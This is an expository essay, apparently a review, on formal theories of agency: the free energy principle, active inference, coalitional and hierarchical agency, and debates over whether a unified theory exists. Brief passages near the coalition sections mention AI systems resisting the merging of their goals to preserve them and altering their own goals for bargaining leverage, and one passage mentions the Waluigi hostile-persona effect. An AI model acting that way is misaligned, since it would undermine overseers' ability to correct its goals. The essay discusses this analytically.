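Here ℑ(x) is the surprise of state x, and ∇ℑ(x) is the direction in which surprise rises fastest. Γ is the strength of the random fluctuations, and Q describes circulation that leaves surprise unchanged. The system behaves roughly like a marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking. The Γ term moves the marble towards the bottom, where it is most likely to be, the Q term moves it around the bowl at a constant height, and the shaking knocks it away again.

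The blanket is used to attribute beliefs to the system. Each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and a probability distribution over what is outside, so the average internal state can be read as a belief about the outside. Since the system moves on average towards lower surprise, its inside looks as if it is revising that belief, and its active states look as if they are bringing about the observations it expects. The system's world model is just the long-run probabilities of the states of its surroundings and its blanket.

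This would give Friston a boundary, perception, a world model and action from very few assumptions. His account of goals is less convincing, because it treats the states a system usually occupies as the ones it seeks. Someone with chronic back pain is usually in pain but does not want to be. Counting only the states a person needs to survive as goals would exclude the pain, but long-run probabilities do not distinguish those states from the rest. Organisms also grow old and die, so they can only be approximately in a steady state, and only for part of their lives.

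### Planning with expected free energy

Friston and colleagues concede that the principle in itself is "just a theoretical exercise" and becomes more interesting when someone writes down a model and uses it to build a system, as in active inference. The free energy defined above scores beliefs about an observation the agent already has, but to plan, the agent has to score observations it might have later.

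Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, describe an agent by two models. The prediction model P gives the probabilities of future states and observations under each plan. The preference model, which can be written C, gives the probabilities that the agent would like them to have. The expected free energy of a plan a is

G(a) = D[P(s | a) ‖ C(s)] + average uncertainty about o given s

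and the agent favours plans for which G is low. The divergence, which they call risk, measures how far the predicted future is from the preferred one. The other term, ambiguity, is high if the agent's observations would tell it little about the state it was in. Da Costa and colleagues connect ambiguity with the habit of looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where one can at least be sure whether they are there.

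Another way of writing the formula separates the pursuit of goals from the search for information:

G(a) ≥ − E[ln C(o)] − E[D(P(s | o, a) ‖ P(s | a))]

E is the average over the observations the plan might lead to. The goal-seeking part, E[ln C(o)], is high if the plan leads to observations the agent prefers. The information-seeking part measures how much the plan's observations would change the agent's belief about the hidden state. The two sides are equal if the agent would draw the same conclusions from an observation under both models.

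A goal in active inference is therefore a prior preference, a probability that the agent gives to an outcome in advance because it wants that outcome. Making C(o) proportional to e^U(o) turns utilities into prior preferences. The tea-maker's utilities were 10 for tea with fresh milk, 6 for black tea and 0 for tea with sour milk, so her prior preferences are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.00004. If the probability that the milk is fresh is 0.7, the goal-seeking part is −3.02 for adding the milk and −4.02 for drinking the tea black. These values differ by 1, as do the expected utilities, 7 and 6.

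The information-seeking part can change her choice. Suppose the milk has a 0.55 probability of being fresh. Adding it then has an expected utility of 5.5, so someone who maximises expected utility drinks her tea black. But if she adds the milk, she will also taste whether it was fresh, which adds 0.69 to the information-seeking part. This is more than the 0.5 she loses in the goal-seeking part, so an active inference agent adds the milk, partly to find out whether it is fresh.

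Active inference reduces to expected utility maximisation if the agent's log-preferences equal its utilities up to a constant, the two sides of the second formula are equal, and the agent always takes the plan with the lowest G. Every plan must also offer the same amount of information, or the utilities must differ by so much that information cannot affect how the plans rank. If the tea-maker's utilities were twice as large, for example, she would lose 1 instead of 0.5 by adding the milk, and she would go back to black tea.

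Active inference requires a fixed rate of exchange between information and utility. Ordinary decision theory does not, since doubling all the utilities makes no difference to what an agent should choose. AIXI tried the risky button only because it could use what it learned on the next press, whereas an active inference agent values even information it will never use. People are sometimes curious about useless things, which counts in favour of active inference as a description of them. It is harder to see why a rational agent should risk sour milk to learn something that would make no difference to anything else she cared about.

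### Does the derivation work?

Most objections to the free energy principle concern its argument from persistence to inference. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) divided Friston's 2013 version of this argument into six steps and found that three fail independently of one another.

One problem is that the literature defines a Markov blanket in two ways. In one definition, the inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. In the other, they are statistically independent once one knows the state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, suppose the tea-maker looks at the clock and then turns to the kettle. The clock affected her brain only through her eyes, but her eyes no longer show it, and her memory of the time still matches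 the clock. Her brain and the clock are therefore not independent, even once one knows the present state of her senses and movements.

Biehl and colleagues also found counterexamples to the central lemma, which was supposed to guarantee that one can describe the system's movement as a descent on free energy. Even when such a description exists, the belief it assigns to the inside can be arbitrarily far from the correct one.

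In their reply to the first version of the critique, Friston and colleagues accepted some of these points but denied that any of them undermined the principle. They said that it applies only to systems that meet both conditions, and acknowledged that early papers had not made this explicit. They also argued that the size of the divergence does not matter as long as it is the same everywhere, because raising a whole landscape by ten metres leaves its slopes unchanged. But they admitted that nothing guarantees this. They took the principle to mean only that one can read a system's behaviour as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that the system minimises free energy.

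This reply saves the principle by weakening its claim. In the newer version, the average internal state for a given state of the blanket represents a belief. In a later revision, Biehl and colleagues called this a different proposal that their critique does not cover. But they pointed out that one could calculate this average from the blanket alone, which makes it unclear whether the system's internal states play any part in the belief.

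Perhaps few systems meet the conditions. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined the simplest systems to which the argument could apply, in which every influence is weak and proportional to its cause. They found that the conditions hold only for a very narrow range of settings. The influences between parts usually have to be symmetrical, so that each part affects its neighbour exactly as its neighbour affects it, but living things depend on asymmetry, for instance to take in food and get rid of waste.

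Aguilera and colleagues also objected that the average movement of a system may be a poor guide to how it actually moves. In one example, a two-variable system spirals in towards its resting point, while the average movement for a given state of the blanket points away from it. For weakly connected systems, they found that the two agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it, which would be an odd restriction for a theory of agency. They compare the principle to the statement that organisms maximise their fitness on average, which could be true of a population without helping anyone predict what a particular animal will do next.

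Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, conceded that the critique had exposed an ambiguity in the equations, but argued that it misinterpreted surprise and free energy, in particular their slopes and minima. The result about how rarely the conditions hold doesn't depend on free energy, so this disagreement doesn't affect it. A defender could argue that natural selection might have found the narrow range where they do hold, since living things are themselves rare among possible arrangements of matter. But someone would have to show that real organisms are in that range, and the need for symmetry makes this unlikely in the simple systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied. Aguilera and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that stronger and more complicated influences would make it even less likely.

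*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a researcher who worked with Friston, aims to give the free energy principle rigorous foundations. It describes the principle as a physicist's intuition that still lacked such foundations when the research began.

### What kind of boundary is a Markov blanket?

Even a sound derivation would leave open what a Markov blanket is. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) distinguish two uses of the term, which they accuse the literature of conflating. Pearl blankets, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are features of a statistical model. A modeller can use them to identify which variables she can ignore when predicting another, and they change if she changes the model. Friston blankets are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and the world. Bruineberg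 and colleagues argue that Pearl blankets are well supported but can settle few philosophical questions, and that Friston blankets could settle more but need strong theoretical assumptions.

The distinction matters because a Markov blanket in a model of the kitchen could just as well surround the kettle, or the tea-maker together with her cup. If the blanket is only a feature of the model, the modeller has chosen where the agent ends, and the theory has not explained it. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that drawing conclusions about reality from a modelling tool is dangerous, but think the two uses are ends of a continuum. Some models describe real boundaries better than others. For example, a model of a cell that puts the boundary at its membrane presumably does this well. But we need knowledge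 of biology to tell which models these are, and the definition of a Markov blanket doesn't provide it.

### A bacterium with nothing to learn

A bacterium could live in a tank where food is equally plentiful everywhere and nothing changes. It would feed, repair its membrane and divide, and its descendants could do the same indefinitely without learning anything. The bacterium seems to persist without a world model, so persistence alone can't make something an agent that infers and plans.

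Friston's side can reply that the principle doesn't require learning. In an unchanging tank the correct belief never changes either, so one can read the bacterium's fixed chemistry as a belief that was right from the start. This answers the objection, but if the bacterium and the tea-maker satisfy the principle equally well, it can't explain why only the tea-maker learns, imagines alternatives and makes plans. The explanation would have to come from the structure of her world model and the variety of her surroundings, which the principle does not specify.

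Critics make the related complaint that the principle cannot be tested. Friston has largely agreed, and compares it to Hamilton's principle in physics, from which one can derive a system's motion after specifying its energies. On this view, experiments test particular models built on the principle. Mathematicians can still find mistakes in the principle's derivation, as Biehl and colleagues did.

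Takuya Isomura and colleagues ran a test of this sort in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023). They stimulated cultures of rat neurons with mixtures of two hidden signals, and the neurons came to respond selectively to one signal or the other. The changes in their connections lowered free energy, as the model predicted. Despite the title, the result supports a specific model of how such neurons learn, and is little evidence about whether flames, bacteria and companies also behave as if they had beliefs.

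The comparison with Hamilton's principle also has a weakness. Physicists can measure masses and forces separately and then predict the motion. Da Costa and colleagues say that any reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns to collect reward) that meets their assumptions is equivalent to some active inference agent, and they present this as a sign of generality. But a modeller who can choose both beliefs and preferences after watching an agent will find it hard to be wrong, so active inference is informative only when something fixes them in advance.

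### Active inference without the principle

These objections don't rule out active inference as a method. Biehl and colleagues say theirs don't affect models that assume from the outset that an agent minimises free energy. Aguilera and colleagues agree that applied models don't depend entirely on the free energy principle, though they think these models owe much of their "intellectual and rhetorical support" to it. An active inference model fitted to people's choices needs the same kind of evidence as any other model, such as better predictions with no more adjustable parameters.

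Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright doubt that free energy will replace other explanations even within neuroscience. In *Explanatory pluralism* (2017), they examined research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Some hypotheses connect it with pleasure, some with wanting, and others with the difference between expected and actual reward. The two concluded that the evidence favours keeping several explanations and does not warrant the claim to a grand unified theory.

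If the principle is more general than these hypotheses, as defenders can say, and different mechanisms might all lower free energy, then researchers can't derive the mechanism from the principle, and it doesn't unify the explanations in that sense. Some active inference models include a specific hypothesis, that dopamine signals how confident the brain is in its plans. This could turn out to be right, but researchers would have to judge it against the other hypotheses on the evidence, and the general principle gives no reason to favor it.

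*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, April 2026), which Friston co-authored, uses the method to say what makes something an agent. It borrows three criteria from the philosophy of action. An action should be intentional, meaning that it comes from the agent's beliefs and desires; rational, meaning that it follows from the agent's understanding of the world; and explainable, meaning that an observer can trace it back to the states that caused it. In an active inference model, the probabilities of hidden states represent beliefs and the prior preferences represent desires, and anyone can inspect both. The first and last criteria closely resemble the standard theory of action, and the model inherits some of that theory's strengths. It gives a clear account of how beliefs and desires combine, but it doesn't show that real agents contain anything of the kind.

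Wilson and colleagues use the example of a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. An agent that enters either arm can't leave. The agent can look only one step ahead, so it can't work out that the cue will help it reach the cheese. It visits the cue anyway, because the cue provides one bit of information, and then goes to the cheese. An agent that maximised expected utility would also visit the cue if it could look two steps ahead.

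Wilson and colleagues measure agency by empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it observes next. At the start, the agent has three actions, but left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so it effectively has two, and its empowerment is 1 bit. In the trap, every action leads to the same observation, and empowerment is 0. After the cue, all three actions have different and predictable results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. They describe agency as intermediate at the start, low in the trap and high after the cue.

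The calculation shows how information can increase control, but empowerment seems a poor measure of agency. With empowerment as the measure, the same agent, with the same preferences, goes from intermediate to high agency by visiting the cue, and would have dropped to low agency by entering an arm. Empowerment therefore measures an agent's situation at least as much as the agent. Wilson and colleagues also mention a version that counts only the actions the agent would choose. By that measure, empowerment is always zero for an agent that reliably finds the cheese, because it never does anything else. In a standard software version of the maze, which divides what the agent sees into 24 possible observations, empowerment starts at its maximum.

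Because of that last problem, they suggested amending active inference so that agents seek information only about things they have preferences over. The tea-maker would then have no reason to sniff a carton whose contents she didn't care about. The amendment brings the theory closer to expected utility, but it still assumes that she has one consistent set of preferences, unlike Richard Ngo's proposal to add conflict between subagents to active inference.

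## One theory for every scale

People are often divided about what they want. The tea-maker may want to take a break and to finish her work, and may bargain with herself about which comes first. In March 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued that companies and states are divided in much the same way. He wants a scale-free theory, one that applies equally to a state, a person or a subagent (a part of an agent that can itself be described as having beliefs and goals). Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simpler agents in 1986, and Ngo hopes to express this idea mathematically.

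Ngo thinks expected utility maximisation suits one-off choices between fixed options, but not agents that learn new concepts. The theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, although agents express both using the same concepts. Someone who learns what caffeine is may change both what she believes about tea and what she wants from it. Agents also act on habits learned by trial and error, long before they know why those habits work.

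He thinks active inference does better because it builds beliefs and goals from the same building blocks. But it lacks a way for goals within a single agent to compete, bargain or deceive one another. His alternative, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a coalition of subagents, which may be coalitions themselves. The coalition holds together because its decision procedures give subagents an incentive to be honest.

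### Dividing ten cakes

Economists already have a standard account of what a group of utility maximisers should want. John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 assumes that each member and the group as a whole meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

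U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + constant

The indifference assumption means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. For both the group and each member, the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, and only a weighted sum of the members' utilities (plus a constant) preserves these averages. If the group also prefers any option that some members prefer and none oppose, all the weights are positive.

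Ngo's example has two agents, Alice and Bob, who each value cakes in proportion to how many they get. With ten cakes to divide, the group's utility is:

| Weights (Alice, Bob) | All ten to Alice | Five each | All ten to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Giving them five cakes each is never the single best option. With equal weights, it ties with every other division, so a bribe of one crumb could be enough for Alice to get all the cakes. They could toss a coin for the cakes, but a utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and whoever lost would have a reason to back out.

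A commenter replied that if Alice's utility is linear, she should be glad to gamble. Suppose Alice and the other person are equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply, and a budget buys ten cakes for the cheaper one or eight for the other. If they split the budget evenly, each gets five cakes or four, an average of 4.5. If they spend it all on the cheaper one, each gets ten cakes half the time, an average of 5. The all-or-nothing result also disappears if each extra cake adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes and both weights are 1, giving each person five cakes yields a total of 4.47, while giving one person all ten yields 3.16.

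The commenter seems right that the example doesn't refute weighted sums. Ngo accepted these points, but said that the approach quickly fails once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. One difficulty is that the group has to find out what its members want, and they can misreport it. Suppose Alice's utilities are 6 for tea and 4 for coffee, and Bob's are 3 and 7. Coffee wins by 11 to 9. If Alice claims hers are 10 and 0, tea wins by 13 to 7.

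A procedure is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by following it honestly. Ngo's example is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. A cutter who doesn't know the chooser's tastes is safest making two pieces that she values equally. But if she knows that the chooser only cares about the icing, she can do better by cutting unevenly, so the rule is incentive-compatible only under some conditions.

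### Fairness and the independence axiom

Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to satisfy the independence axiom, under which adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options doesn't change which is better. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, rejects this axiom because a group may care about being fair across everything that might have happened.

In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would love and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob has already done well out of the plan. The following utilities fit the story:

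| Plan | Bob | Alice | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 9.6 | 11.48 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

The sum is higher for Boston in both cases, as independence requires. Garrabrant's rule takes a geometric average of the members' expected utilities, which ranks the plans in the same order as the product if both members count equally. The rule ranks Boston higher when California is impossible, but ranks Atlanta higher as the fallback when California is likely.

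Once the job falls through, someone could try to money-pump the couple by offering to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because they still count the worlds in which Bob got the job and stick to the plan that was fair beforehand.

Commenters suggested two ways to keep the independence axiom. Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off, though Garrabrant assumes they have no efficient way to do this. Or one could treat "Boston after losing the California job" as a different outcome from "Boston", so that an ordinary utility function fits the couple's choices. But if one can always redescribe outcomes this way, almost any choice can satisfy the axiom.

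Fairness is a less common objection to independence than the axiom's conflict with certain seemingly rational preferences. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, which defends the axiom, calls this conflict the standard objection and cites the preferences that Maurice Allais described as an example. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million, and this combination of preferences violates the axiom.

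Allais's example concerns one person's attitude to risk, while Garrabrant's concerns what two people owe each other. Garrabrant thinks an individual can reasonably treat her own conflicting preferences the way the couple treat each other. This is a large step, because it is unclear whether the tea-maker's wish for a break can be wronged as a spouse can.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo suggests different procedures for beliefs, actions and values. Subagents would form beliefs by trading in a prediction market. A share in "the milk is fresh" pays 1 if the milk is fresh and nothing if it isn't. A subagent that puts the probability at 0.7 will buy at a price of 0.5, expecting to gain 0.2 a share, and its purchases push the price up. The price serves as the whole agent's belief. Subagents that predict badly lose money and influence. Ngo finds some support in work by Andrew Critch, which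 implies that utility maximisers who disagree about the future should bet their influence on their predictions.

A market is less suitable for choosing actions. A subagent can profit by predicting one step of making tea, but to get tea it has to control every step. Ngo therefore suggests an auction for control. If one subagent expects a reward of 7 from making tea and another expects 6 from continuing to work, the first can outbid the second. The winner pays its bid, carries out its plan and collects the reward, so it loses money if it exaggerates how good the plan is. One reader objected that a subagent might still overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later.

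Neither procedure settles what is worth wanting, because no later observation shows whether rest was better than work. Ngo suggests a random ballot for values, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Suppose one subagent wants to rest, another wants to work, and each has half the votes. Each values its favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a cup of tea at 7. If they vote for their favourites, each gets 5 on average, so both would gain by agreeing to vote for tea.

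The agreement would have to be binding, though, because a subagent that broke it and voted for its favourite would have an even chance of getting 10 or 7, an average of 8.5, while the one that kept it would expect only 3.5. Ngo acknowledges another weakness, that subagents that expect to bargain have a reason to start from extreme positions.

Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers who can't foresee every decision they will face would bargain over how to make decisions, and would often settle on something like this combination. One could then call the market's prices the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes the coalition's goals. He describes all this as vague and tentative, and offers no proof.

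### Would the coalition last?

One commenter argued that any sensible merger produces a utility maximiser. Two agents that merge should want an arrangement on the Pareto frontier, where neither can do better without the other doing worse. If the agents have the same beliefs and can use lotteries, every arrangement on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. A coalition that doesn't maximise such a sum could therefore make one member better off without making the other worse off.

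Ngo replied that agents may be unable to reach the frontier without giving someone too much power. A couple who divide decisions will sometimes make conflicting choices. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything while considering both spouses' wishes, but few people would trust a spouse with that much power. Countries accept the inefficiency of democracy for similar reasons. The commenter's argument is sound for ideal bargainers, but Ngo's reply limits how much it implies about real ones.

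Another commenter suggested that two AI systems could solve the problem of trust by building a successor together, checking its code and handing their resources over to it. Ngo answered that this works only if each system has an explicit utility function to merge, which a neural network may not have. A system could also change its own goals before the merger to get better terms, for example by making itself furious whenever it doesn't get cake.

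A critic of Ngo's proposal doubted that capable agents need subagents. A basic chess program searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed rule, and MC-AIXI-CTW learned several games by planning towards a single reward. The critic also expected close coalitions to turn into machines with one purpose, much as a Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms, looks and behaves like a single jellyfish. Subagents that bargain might pick a leader at random, which would produce an ordinary utility maximiser.

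Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is far from efficient. In the random ballot above, each subagent would get an expected 5, while a compromise would give both 7. He conceded that coalitions can collapse, as democracies can, but thought that countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind those that don't. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, he had suggested that AI systems might resist having their goals merged into one, because keeping its existing goals helps an agent achieve them.

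Ngo also concedes that very simple subagents, such as one that reaches for a cup, could be utility maximisers with narrow aims. He expects coalitions and AIXI-like agents to converge at the limit of ability, though only well beyond what he would call superintelligence. Coalitional agency would then apply to agents that are complicated enough to need several models of the world but can't plan for everything. This range is wide and probably includes people and companies, but it doesn't cover every scale.

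Other commenters doubted that the scales in between are alike. A person's organs live or die together, so evolution strongly favours cooperation between them, whereas neighbours can prosper at each other's expense. Developers usually train an AI model as a single unit, which may favour the scale of the whole model in the same way. Small groups, whose members all know one another, also work differently from large ones, which need rules and officials. Another commenter expected selection to set how far ahead agents plan, so that a company can make ten-year investments only if no competitor could bankrupt it sooner.

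A defender of a single theory could include the overlap between members' interests as a variable, high for organs and lower for neighbours. The same equations might then hold at every scale and give different results. But much of the explanation would depend on this variable, and one would have to study evolution, training or company law to find its value.

### Relating a whole to its parts

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, similarly wants a theory of what he calls hierarchical agency. He compares the present to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict and cooperation but had no common mathematics for it. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he sets three requirements for a formalism. It should represent a whole and its parts as the same type of object, represent goals and beliefs, and be rich enough to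 describe real situations, such as a whole gaining agency at its members' expense.

His main example of the last is a cult. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he explains that cults are hard to model because the members approve of what they are doing and their utility functions match what the cult wants, so their preferences don't reveal a problem. Yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to the group. In a family that works well, by contrast, belonging gives each member more power to act. The reverse can also happen, when the parts take so much agency from the whole that it falls apart.

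Kulveit finds that existing theories cover only some of this. Game theory works well for agents at the same level, such as two people or two countries. Social choice theory describes how members' preferences determine a group decision, but the result is typically something like a contract, which isn't an agent. The theory also gives no easy way to express what a company wants of its employees, such as more loyalty. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames offer flexible ways to divide an agent from its environment, but the objects in them have no goals.

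Markets come closer, because traders set the prices and prices influence the traders. Kulveit suspects markets are still too limited, and worries that traders with less computing power would be driven out. Filan points out that one theory based on auctions avoids this by giving every bidder some money, so that even a bidder that has been unlucky a million times can try again. Kulveit also sees promise in active inference, because it represents everything as roughly one type of thing, a belief.

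He would eventually like to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* took up the more basic problem of how to tell whether several agents form one agent at all. In the reviewer's toy model, a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each agent's toss can show intent, because that agent might believe its opponent would exploit a predictable choice. But the pair of tosses can't show collective intent, because no utility function makes a random result better than every definite one. The test separates individual from collective intent, but the reviewer calls the model extremely simplistic.

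### How much has been formalised?

By late 2026 part of Ngo's idea had a mathematical treatment, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025). It represents an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, much like the prior preferences of active inference, and takes agent i's utility for outcome o to be log Pᵢ(o). A group combines its members by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results to sum to one:

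P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

A member benefits if the average of log Pᵢ is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose one subagent gives probabilities of 0.90 to tea, 0.08 to cake and 0.02 to a biscuit, and another gives 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. With equal weights, the pool gives 0.918, 0.041 and 0.041. Each subagent's average rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the pool shifts probability towards tea, which both favour. Averaging the two distributions instead would lower it to −0.417.

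Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never benefit some members without harming others. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the pooled probability lies between the members' own, so if one member gives tea a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.7, the first loses. Some sets of agents also can't all gain, whatever their weights.

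The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement because it represents both a whole and its parts as probability distributions. Replacing an agent with subagents that pool to the same distribution leaves the larger group's distribution unchanged. But what benefits an agent may not benefit all its subagents. A person may gain from joining a productive team while the part of her that wants to sleep loses, so whether a group is good for its members can depend on whether one counts agents or their subagents as the members.

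This theory also makes it easy to find subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent's distribution can be split into any number of different distributions, so a split is no evidence that the agent really contains those parts. They accept that the components need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a neural network.

This limits what follows from their main application, the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful makes it easier to bring out a hostile persona. They show that if a helpful component gains enough weight, no other component on the helpful side loses any, and the model's overall behaviour barely changes, then an opposed component must gain weight too. The result explains how the effect could arise, but someone would still have to show that a real model contains such components.

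Much of coalitional agency remains a sketch. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted sum of the members' log-utilities, which is Harsanyi's rule again, and converts the total into probabilities. The main theorems take the members' distributions as given, so they don't address whether members would report their distributions honestly or how they would bargain over the weights. No comparable theorem supports Ngo's combination of markets, auctions and votes.

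Kulveit's cult example is a problem for the theory too. A member who has come to want exactly what the cult wants has the same distribution as the cult, so by this measure she loses nothing by belonging to it. Detecting a loss would require comparing her with who she was before she joined.

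## The case against expecting one theory

Ngo proposes coalitional agency to replace expected utility maximisation, which he thinks has too many gaps. Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on AIXI's difficulties with embeddedness, agrees about the gaps but doubts that a better general theory would fill them. Wyeth thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents, and he doesn't expect "a very clean theory" of bounded agents, which have limited time, memory and information. Different models might suit different aspects of agency.

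Wyeth made this argument in *We are confused about agency*, which LessWrong's topic page *Agent foundations* dates to 17 February 2026, and in the comments below it. The essay is mainly about the slogan in its title, and Wyeth objects to the word "confused" because confusion is worse than ignorance. A tea-maker who doesn't know whether the milk is fresh is ignorant, but one who doesn't know that milk can spoil lacks a concept she needs.

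Wyeth is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong description of what researchers know about agency. That figure is not the probability that there is no unified theory, and he gives no number for his doubts about a clean theory of bounded agents. Someone could agree that "confused" is the wrong word and still expect a unified theory, since researchers may have the right concepts long before anyone fits them together.

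### Wyeth's reasons

One reason not to expect a single theory is that a large literature on agency already exists. It comes from statisticians, economists, game theorists and computer scientists, who share powerful concepts such as probability. Wyeth thinks this work is very likely enough to explain most of the concepts one needs, though it is hard for one person to learn enough of it to see the connections. He doesn't claim to have done so, but says that the more he has studied, the better he has found existing work to be at modelling agency.

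This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the field is starting from nothing, but it is weak evidence against a unified theory. If economists and computer scientists keep finding the same concepts useful, that may be because they are studying one subject.

His analogy with life, where shared principles work through many mechanisms, gives him a better reason. A bacterium finds food by swimming straight while conditions improve and turning at random when they worsen. The tea-maker finds the kettle by remembering where kettles usually are, and a company finds customers by commissioning a survey. Some general facts about search apply to all three, but nobody could work out how the bacterium swims from how the company designs its survey.

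Still, a variety of mechanisms doesn't rule out a short theory of what they have in common. In an earlier essay, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?*, Wyeth says there may be a concise theory of intelligence whether or not the human brain uses it.

Wyeth's most distinctive reason is that agents invent theory. Someone who learns that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain may brew her tea for longer there. To explain what she does, a theory of agents has to include a little physics, and once she learns some statistics, it has to include that too. He asks why a theory with probability at its core should include only the rule for revising beliefs and not the endless study of particular families of probability distributions. He isn't sure that a finite set of concepts would be enough to understand agency.

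Judging by AIXI, this argument doesn't seem to work for ideal agents. AIXI's definition fits on one line and doesn't mention boiling points, but AIXI could learn about them. A theory can explain how an agent learns without containing everything it might learn, much as a finite grammar can cover sentences that nobody has spoken yet.

The argument is stronger for bounded agents. AIXI considers every program, so it needs no concepts to start with, though the weights it gives the programs can greatly affect its performance. An agent that can consider only a few programs also needs good concepts and shortcuts, and its behaviour depends heavily on which ones it has. Wyeth's series *Meta-theory of rationality* raises the same issue for designers, who have to decide which concepts to build into an intelligent machine and which to let it discover.

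Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI alignment researcher, agreed that agents keep adding to the theory of agents, but thought one could still pick out a core. He suggested that this core consists of whatever a mind converges on over time, whatever determines its ultimate effects, and whatever is reflectively stable, meaning it survives when the mind examines and modifies itself. For example, he thinks he could decide never to torture anyone pointlessly, and would keep to that decision through any changes he chose to make to himself.

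These tests might distinguish the rule for revising beliefs, which most minds would have reason to keep, from a shortcut that a mind drops when it finds a better one. But they may not identify a single core. Benson-Tilsen expects all minds to share some stable elements, but expects others, including values, to be specific to individual minds. A unified theory could cover the shared elements, but there might be too few of them to explain much about any particular agent.

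### Anomalies and Einstein

Ngo replied that Wyeth had misunderstood the slogan. Researchers who say they are confused mean that their current theory, expected utility maximisation, has enough anomalies and limitations to suggest that a much better one remains to be found, not that they have no theory. He compared them to physicists before Einstein. Someone could have told those physicists that many successful equations already used space and time, and that they should concentrate on the confusions that mattered for their immediate problems. Ngo thinks this would have been bad advice.

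Wyeth answered that special relativity did come from a definite problem, which was that light has the same measured speed for observers moving at different constant speeds. He added that Einstein was unusual in having replaced one elegant theory with another, and that most scientific progress outside physics doesn't look like this. Physicists may have reason to expect a grand unified theory, but Wyeth sees no such reason for bounded rationality.

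Another commenter replied that some of Einstein's thought experiments about synchronising clocks are hard to tell from a philosopher's reasoning about time. Einstein's 1905 paper supports both commenters. It opens with the specific puzzle that physicists explained the current in a coil differently depending on whether the coil or a nearby magnet was moving, though the current was the same. It then discusses what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. But the dispute is about how Einstein found his theory, so it doesn't show whether a comparable theory of agency exists.

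The history of astronomy shows that an anomaly may or may not point to a new theory. In the nineteenth century, the orbits of Uranus and Mercury both departed slightly from what astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory. Astronomers explained Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach with Mercury and named the proposed planet Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein explained the orbit with general relativity in 1915. Astronomers had reason to search for a planet in both cases, so the anomalies alone didn't show which one required a new theory.

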